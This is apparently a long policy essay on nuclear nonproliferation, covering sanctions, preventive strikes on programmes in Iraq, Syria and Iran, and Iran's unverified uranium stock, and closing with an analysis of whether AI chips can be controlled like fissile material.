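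Congress tried again in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, under which Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this until Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. In 1990, when the United States no longer needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union, Bush stopped certifying and aid ended. By then Pakistan could build a bomb. It tested one in May 1998, two weeks after India had resumed testing, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries. The United States lifted most of these sanctions in 2001, when it again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

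Jayita Sarkar, another of Miller's reviewers, thinks the nonproliferation laws calmed critics in Congress but did little else, and that American policy remained as selective in practice as before. Carter, for example, waived the 1978 act to send reactor fuel to India. Miller answers that the United States threatened sanctions far more often after 1964 than before, including against allies. The record in South Korea and Taiwan supports him, but a government in Pakistan's position had good reason to expect a waiver.

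North Korea had almost no trade with the United States and received no protection from it, so Washington had little to withdraw. A bargain worked better for a time. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and a gradual end to hostile relations. The freeze lasted eight years. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller points out that the United States kept delaying the promised benefits, and that North Korea then began enriching uranium in secret. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the NPT, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

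The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions since that test, and in 2017 it banned most of North Korea's main exports. The sanctions have made the country poorer but have not stopped the programme. Nearly all of North Korea's trade is with China, which has never enforced the sanctions strictly enough to threaten the North Korean government's survival. President Trump met Kim Jong-un three times in 2018 and 2019, but the talks failed, and North Korea went on developing weapons and missiles (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, *From Crisis to Opportunity*, 2020). In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

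### Iran

For about 25 years the United States tried largely alone to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Its sanctions had little effect because the two countries had done little business since Iran's 1979 revolution. Sanctions began to hurt Iran when others joined in. The Security Council imposed its first in 2006, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, while the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half.

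The pressure led to a deal in July 2015 between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and agreed to enrich with about 5,000. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

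Sanctions brought Iran to negotiate, but they were only part of the reason for the nuclear deal. Iran had refused for years to give up enrichment, and the talks succeeded after President Obama accepted that it could keep a limited enrichment programme. Miller agrees that such inducements were important in Iran's case.

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The new sanctions cut Iran's oil exports further than the earlier ones had. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further.

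The two rounds of sanctions did similar damage to Iran's economy but had opposite results. Before 2015, Iran could end the pressure by accepting limits it found tolerable. After 2018, it was under pressure even though it had accepted those limits, and American demands had grown to include a complete end to enrichment. The second round was also politically weaker because fewer countries supported it.

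The deal's negotiators had expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then use a veto to protect it. They therefore agreed that if any party complained to the Security Council of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no country could block the return of sanctions. The Trump administration tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most of the Council answered that the United States had given up the right by leaving the deal.

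Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors fully, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the Security Council's 15 members supported it. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China said the restored sanctions had no legal force, and Iran cut back its cooperation with inspectors again. The procedure worked as designed, but it could not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions.

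### Libya and Ukraine

Richard Nephew, who worked on the sanctions that preceded the 2015 deal, has argued that governments have little reason to change course if they believe "almost nothing" they do will satisfy those punishing them. Miller thinks the United States has given them reason to believe this several times. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed in place until the United States invaded in 2003.

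Libya is the example other governments cite most. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for an end to sanctions and informal assurances about his security. In 2011 rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that disarming Libya had been preparation for invading it.

Libya is limited evidence about why governments keep or give up nuclear weapons. Qaddafi's fall cannot explain why North Korea wanted a bomb, because it had tested one five years earlier, though his fall may well be a reason to keep it. Qaddafi was also a long way from a bomb when he gave up his weapons program in 2003, with many of his centrifuge parts still in their crates. NATO intervened because he was attacking his own people during an uprising, which no one had promised to allow. But a ruler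 deciding whether to disarm will care more about what happened to Qaddafi than about whether NATO broke its word.

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, more than Britain, France and China combined. It agreed to send them to Russia, which supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke this promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

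Britain and the United States did not break their promises to Ukraine, because they had promised very little. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees". Ukraine's partners had to go to the Security Council only if an attack involved nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. In Knopf's terms, three countries had promised not to attack Ukraine, but nobody had promised to defend it.

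People still disagree about whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Russian factories serviced the warheads, which would have become unreliable after some years without that work. Many of the missiles were designed to hit the United States and were poorly suited to targets in western Russia. People who think the deterrent was usable reply that Ukraine held the warheads and had a factory in Dnipro that had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles. Its engineers could probably have replaced the code locks eventually, or rebuilt the warheads with the same fissile material.

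The second group may be right about the engineering, but the work would have taken time and money. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, Washington and Moscow both threatened to isolate it, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before the work was finished. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nothing else would protect it from Russia. Events have supported his view of Russia, but they do not show that Ukraine could have kept the weapons safely long enough to use them as a deterrent.

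### American allies in 2026

Doubts about American protection have made some of the same allies reconsider. In March 2025, President Macron of France renewed his 2020 offer to discuss how French nuclear weapons might protect the rest of Europe. *European Deterrence at a Crossroads* (Chevreuil, 2025) notes that the offer meant much more than it had five years earlier, because Russia had by then used nuclear threats throughout its war in Ukraine. The same week as Macron's renewed offer, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons.

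The question of whether Germany should have its own nuclear weapons seemed settled when Brandt signed the NPT, but it had reopened by April 2026. In *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, Payne (2026) revisits the debate of the 1960s, when Strauss feared that the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in". Germans are mainly discussing whether to share in French or British protection, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*. Germany is also spending heavily on long-range conventional missiles and missile defence. A German bomb would violate both the NPT and the 1990 treaty on reunification.

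Interest is stronger in South Korea, where polls regularly find that about 70 per cent of the public want their country to have its own bomb. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build one if the North Korean threat grew worse. Three months later he and President Biden agreed that South Korea would have more say in American nuclear planning and would keep to the NPT. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, opposes a South Korean bomb. But in November 2025 the United States agreed to support South Korean plans for civil enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies it had worked to deny Park in the 1970s. With them, South Korea could build a bomb much faster if it later decided to.

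Some Americans have long thought that trustworthy friendly countries should be free to acquire nuclear weapons. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, answered in 1965 that he doubted Washington could choose who got them once it began making exceptions, or that it could stay out of a war between nuclear-armed countries (Dalton 2026).

South Korea still has a great deal to lose. It gets about a third of its electricity from reactors that run on imported fuel, and it depends on foreign trade and about 28,500 American troops. By Miller's reasoning, it should be among the easiest countries to deter. But deterrence requires South Koreans to believe that the United States would punish them for building a bomb and defend them if they did not. Macdonald warned in 2019 that if the United States retreated from its alliances, it would have less influence and its allies would have a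 stronger reason to arm.

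## What did attacks on nuclear programmes achieve?

The United States decided against bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964, but several governments have since attacked the plants of weaker states. Policymakers call this counterproliferation, meaning force or sabotage against a programme that nonproliferation has failed to stop. The bombs usually destroyed the buildings they hit, but it is much harder to say whether the attacks kept anyone from getting nuclear weapons.

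### Who attacks, and when

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear plants or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if the two countries had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference.

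In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear programmes of countries without the bomb, starting in 1942. Most took place during wars already under way. The table lists the main ones and adds the attacks on Iran since he wrote.

| Year | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs | Plant in occupied Norway making heavy water for Germany's reactor research | Interrupted production; saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock |
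| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor | Destroyed it |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Unfinished power station at Bushehr, Iran | Damaged it repeatedly |
| 1991 | United States and allies | Many Iraqi plants | Damaged some and missed others |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, Iraq | Set back one enrichment method |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi plant with machine tools for centrifuges | Only nuclear target in a wider campaign |
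| 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria | Destroyed it |
| 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States | Iran's enrichment plants and related sites | Destroyed or badly damaged them |

Governments have also planned attacks and dropped them. The Soviet Union asked for American help in striking a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants but negotiated a freeze instead, partly because of the likely damage from a Korean war. These cases qualify the statistical finding about retaliation and condemnation. A government may pay little attention to either while planning an attack, then call it off because of them.

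Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with it. Iran and Israel fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the following year. The forecast was wrong, but the attack still fit the pattern behind it, that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programmes of countries they have already fought.

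### Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. It was under IAEA safeguards. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started running, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

Iraq never got a bomb, and France refused to help its nuclear programme again. Many people therefore regard Osirak as the model of a successful preventive attack. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote in 2010 that the attack had halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out", but the political science blog Duck of Minerva disputed this.

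Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Before 1981, Iraqi work towards a bomb had been "both directionless and disorganized" (her article, quoted by USC Dornsife). In a policy brief for the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she added that Iraq had wanted to use Osirak to train its scientists, not to make plutonium for weapons. They would need those skills if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors.

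After the Osirak raid, Saddam gave the nuclear programme far more money and people. The political scientist Dan Reiter estimated that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). Iraq also moved from a reactor that inspectors visited to enrichment plants they did not know about.

Braut-Hegghammer sees some success in the raid, because it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq was also at war with Iran throughout this period, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, so the raid can't account for all of the programme's growth. Her judgement that Iraq stood "on the threshold" of a weapons capability by 1991 is also debatable. Iraq had learned a great deal but had enriched very little uranium, and its crash effort to extract weapons-usable uranium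 from research reactor fuel was unfinished when the Gulf War began.

Saddam caused that war himself by invading Kuwait in 1990. If he had waited a few years, Osirak might now be the standard example of a raid that backfired. Israel gained time in 1981 but had no plan for using it, and was lucky that Saddam invaded when he did.

### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it, but President George W. Bush refused. He thought the air force could easily destroy the target, but that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

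Few leaders condemned the raid. Israel did not publicly admit to it until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, denied that it had been a reactor and did not rebuild it. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and the jihadist group Islamic State later controlled the area for several years.

In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why the results in Iraq and Syria differed. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding isn't worthwhile, especially if it depends on a foreign supplier, as Syria did. A country halfway to making its own fissile material may work harder after an attack, as Iraq did. A country that can already make fissile material, such as Iran, loses the least time and has the most reason to finish. This hypothesis rests on very few cases, and Iraq in 1981 was arguably closer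 to the start than to halfway.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The 1991 bombing of Iraq was far heavier than the Osirak raid, but it did not eliminate the nuclear programme because American planners did not know where most of it was. Their target list included two nuclear sites when the war started, and UN inspectors eventually found more than 20.

The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. IAEA inspectors and a special UN commission could go almost anywhere, interview scientists, seize documents and destroy equipment. No undefeated country has accepted inspections like these. By 1994 the inspectors had removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium. Iraq cheated and obstructed them at first, so their success depended heavily on its defeat, sanctions and the threat of more bombing. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for blocking inspections.

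The arrangement broke down in 1998. Inspectors withdrew just before American and British air strikes that December, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Western intelligence agencies then had to rely on satellite images, defectors and guesses. They had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and were determined not to do so again.

In 2002 the Bush administration said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited aluminium tubes that it believed were for centrifuges, and reports of uranium purchases in Niger. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that the documents about Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

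The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Debs and Monteiro's theory of hidden programmes allows for mistaken attacks on programmes that no longer exist, but inspectors were supplying better evidence while the troops were assembling.

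### Sabotage in Iran

Iran's opponents began with methods short of open war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It probably broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020.

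In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and two days later announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. Iran had been exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal since 2019, but it used the sabotage as an occasion to go much further. The uranium that now worries inspectors most dates from after that announcement.

### The strikes of June 2025

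On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations over undeclared nuclear material and work at four locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* pointed out that the agency had found no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, but Israel claimed that Iran was close to a bomb. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

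The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Its bombers dropped 14 of its largest penetrating bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

The physical damage was severe. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) noted that satellite images also showed the destruction of plants that prepare uranium for enrichment or turn it into the metal required for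 a bomb's core. Outsiders have had to rely on such images because no inspector has been inside the bombed plants since the strikes.

### The war of 2026

The IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. On 27 February 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026). Satellite images showed regular activity at the bombed plants, which inspectors could not explain. Iran and the United States had just finished a round of talks without a deal when the war began on 28 February.

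American and Israeli forces hit the main nuclear sites again. The IAEA detected no rise in radiation in the first days. By June the two sides had a ceasefire and were discussing an agreement under which Iran would dilute or give up its most enriched uranium. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* called this Iran's central concession and expected a 15- to 20-year ban on enrichment.

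No such agreement was in force by mid-November. President Trump said the United States did not need one, and Iranian officials refused to send the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

The fighting also spread well beyond the nuclear sites. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the station then needed its emergency diesel generators. A campaign to reduce a nuclear danger thus put a working nuclear power station in a neighbouring country at risk. Attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, were still going on in November. Iran said that two supertankers carrying four million barrels had been disabled.

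### The missing uranium

Just before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Nobody outside Iran has verified its location since then.

The usual estimate that this could yield about ten bombs comes from dividing the uranium-235 in the stockpile by 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which gives 10.6. Further enrichment would leave some of the uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste were 20 per cent uranium-235, Iran would get about 252 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, enough for nine bombs. An experienced designer could make a bomb with less than 25 kilograms, so the total could exceed ten.

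Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 60 from uranium at 60 per cent, if the operators accept a lot of waste. One of Iran's advanced centrifuges does about five units a year, so 175 of them, less than 1 per cent of the number the strikes knocked out, could turn the 60 per cent uranium into a bomb's worth in about a month. Iran would still have to convert the enriched uranium to metal and build a working weapon.

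The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms of the stock are buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Iran keeps most of the stock as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a small crew could move if it could reach them.

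*Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) describes a CNN report, based on people familiar with American intelligence, that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined entrances to protect its uranium. Trump had reportedly blocked a ground mission to seize it. By August, American agencies reportedly thought Iranians could still reach the uranium at Isfahan through a narrow opening. All of this comes from unnamed officials in one of the countries at war.

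Inspectors know even less about the Isfahan plant that they were due to visit on 13 June 2025. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

### Who is keeping the inspectors out

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power station, in the last quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented access to the bombed sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to allow access.

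Iran replies that its attackers destroyed the monitoring system and that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Its ambassador repeated this argument in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In September, Iran had called routine inspections while it was under attack "irrational". Iran also fears, much as Moscow did in 1946, that inspectors' findings would help bombers choose their targets.

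Each side's argument has some merit. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation". But Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites in late 2025, and the NPT does not release a member from safeguards because another state has bombed it. Because Iran has not cooperated, the agency says it cannot rule out that declared material has been diverted, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

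### The law on preventive force

The UN Charter forbids the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also use force to forestall an attack that is about to happen. They usually apply a test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A preventive attack fails this test almost by definition, because the danger it aims to remove is not yet imminent.

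Israel argued in 1981 that it had to act before Osirak started up, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. It had a stronger case for self-defence in its 2025 attack on Iran, because the two were already in conflict and Iran had fired missiles at Israeli cities. But with no evidence that Iran was assembling a weapon, it is hard to show that a nuclear attack was imminent.

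Fuhrmann also cites a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that protects nuclear power stations. It would therefore apply to Bushehr but probably not to Natanz or Osirak. Israel, the United States and Iran have not ratified it.

Fuhrmann and Kreps noted in later work that attacks delayed a programme most when they came early, long before a bomb was near, but that an attacker's legal claim to self-defence is weakest at that stage.

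The UN's reaction has depended a good deal on who did the bombing. On 19 June 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel to accept safeguards, but imposed no penalty. In 2007 it took no action over the strike on Syria.

In June 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Russia, China and Pakistan drafted a resolution calling for a ceasefire, but the Council never voted on it, and the United States could have vetoed it. The IAEA's board held a special session on 2 March 2026, two days after the new war began. In September it referred Iran to the Council for failing to comply with its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. A permanent member of the Council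 can use preventive force without formal condemnation, although none of this has made such force lawful.

### The case that the strikes on Iran succeeded

In June 2025 Iran had three working enrichment plants and a stock of uranium it could have enriched to weapons grade within weeks. By November 2026 those plants were in ruins, and outsiders knew of no working enrichment plant in Iran. It has not tested a bomb. Even if the uranium survives, much of it is under rubble that satellites monitor constantly, and any attempt to dig it out would invite another strike.

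The loss of the plants that make uranium metal matters too, because a bomb needs every step in the chain. Years of sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60 per cent. After two rounds of bombing, it was at least negotiating over giving that uranium up. Supporters of the strikes can also cite Iraq, where delay was enough because something else then stopped the programme. They need to show only that rebuilding will take long enough for Iran's government or its policy to change.

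Attacks may not delay a programme for long. A preliminary American intelligence assessment in June 2025 estimated that the strikes on Iran had set its programme back a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said up to two years. Robert Johnson, the State Department planner, had thought a delay of four or five years too short to justify attacking China.

### The case that they failed

The strikes destroyed the centrifuges, which Iran knows how to build, but left the enriched uranium, which had taken it years to make. Because of the strikes, the IAEA also no longer knows where that uranium is. Before June 2025, inspectors measured it regularly and would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had moved it or enriched it further. Now Iran could do either without the inspectors knowing. "The capability is largely still there," Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council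 on Foreign Relations, said in August.

Iran also has more reason to want a bomb than it did before the attacks. Two nuclear-armed states have attacked it twice in nine months, but neither has attacked North Korea since that country tested a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran, unlike Iraq or Syria, had the skilled people to rebuild without foreign help. One possible site is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* singled out.

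Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants, but eight months later he went to war again, and the nuclear programme was again one of his main reasons. The strikes therefore did badly on stability. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb without killing anyone, and inspectors could check that it was working.

On present evidence, the strikes delayed the programme by an uncertain amount of time, but they also left the world unable to monitor it. The delay looks real for an arsenal of dozens of weapons, because a country with no large enrichment plants is further from building one. It is less convincing for a first bomb or two, since a small hidden plant and a few of those cylinders might be enough.

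### What evidence would decide it

Inspectors could quickly settle most of the dispute if they were able to weigh the uranium. Finding nearly all of it still in the tunnels, with the cylinders intact, would make the claim that Iran could not or dared not reach it much stronger. A missing tenth would be enough for a bomb.

They would also need to see what is in the undeclared part of Iran's centrifuge industry. In 2021 the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, so a count of the wrecked machines at Natanz and Fordow can't show how many exist elsewhere. The Isfahan plant might be empty or hold the 175 centrifuges needed for a first bomb.

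The effect on Iran's intentions will take much longer to establish. Researchers would need to know whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb before June 2025, and whether they decided to afterwards, which they could learn only from documents or the people involved. For Osirak, comparable evidence became available after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Braut-Hegghammer published her history 30 years after the raid.

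## How far do AI chips resemble fissile material?

Nuclear nonproliferation could focus on fissile material because every bomb needs it and nobody can copy it. Supporters of chip controls hope to restrict AI through chips in the same way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, so that governments know where each one is. They intend this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain a great power such as China.

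*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium, since both are slow, expensive processes that outsiders can measure. It adds that a chip is more like a centrifuge, because the chip carries out the training as a centrifuge carries out the enrichment. On that reading, the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. Chips are easier to withhold than centrifuges, but a trained model is much harder to keep from others than enriched uranium.

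| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use item | A single company at some steps | AI |
| Ease of detection | Material is radioactive, but a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | Chips give off no radiation, but a large data centre uses a lot of power | Depends on the size of the plant or data centre |
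| Civilian demand | Mostly power stations | Almost every industry | Nuclear |
| Loss of value | Very little over decades | Chips fall behind within a few years | AI, at the frontier |
| Copying | Impossible | A finished model copies like any other file | Nuclear |
| Whether a little is enough | About 25 kilograms of uranium-235 makes a bomb | Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips; running a copy takes far fewer | AI, for training only |

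### What makes chips controllable

When Britain tried to keep inverters from Pakistan in 1978, it had to worry about a dozen other countries that might supply them. Chip controls involve far fewer suppliers, and a small team cannot build an advanced chip in a workshop, as the teams Kemp describes did with centrifuges. A rule can also cover AI chips for data centres without touching phones or laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

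A few smuggled chips are of little use for a very large training run. An American order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold for such a run at 10²⁶ calculations. If Nvidia's H100 chip runs at 30 per cent of its top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, it does about 300 trillion calculations a second, and the run would take about 39,000 chips 100 days. Someone with 400 chips would need almost 27 years. By contrast, a tenth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would be enough for a bomb.

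Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark results. This supports controlling chips, but such correlations come from comparing models trained with hugely different amounts of compute, so they are weaker evidence about two rivals whose resources are fairly close.

Chips also go out of date, whereas Iran's enriched uranium will be as useful in 2040 as it is now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a stockpile just large enough to train a leading model would be a quarter of the size needed a year later. A country under an embargo therefore has to keep finding new chips.

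Detection is more complicated. Radiation detectors at a port cannot detect a crate of chips, and the methods nuclear inspectors use to identify uranium have no equivalent for chips. A large data centre is easier to find because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But its power use alone does not show whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has tested it systematically on customers trying to hide their work.

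Engineers could also make chips report their location, which uranium cannot do. A chip would time signals from several known places and calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to tell which country it is in. Counting a chip's calculations securely is harder. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

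### Three objections from 2025

By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is useful for almost everything, that no input to it can be fully withheld, and that its strategic value increases gradually, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not.

The objection about general use has become stronger since the essay appeared in June 2025. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing wants cheap AI throughout Chinese manufacturing (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). American companies depend on Chinese work too, with prominent developers building products on open Chinese models (Hsiao, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, 2026). Controls on AI therefore affect many people with no military purpose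 and give many firms a commercial reason to evade them.

Chips can be withheld, though not completely. Chinese companies got restricted chips through smugglers and rented others in foreign data centres. In November 2026 Washington moved to close off the rented ones, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would not expect such a delay if it had easy substitutes. AI Frontiers accepted that export controls can buy time, and nuclear export controls rarely achieved more than that.

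The essay also warned that slightly weaker open models might be good enough for most purposes, which would make controlling the best ones less useful. Moonshot released one such open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and British and American government testers found the model well behind at attacking computer networks. A follower's model may therefore be good enough for office work but still fall short in the uses that worry governments most.

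### Stealing a finished model

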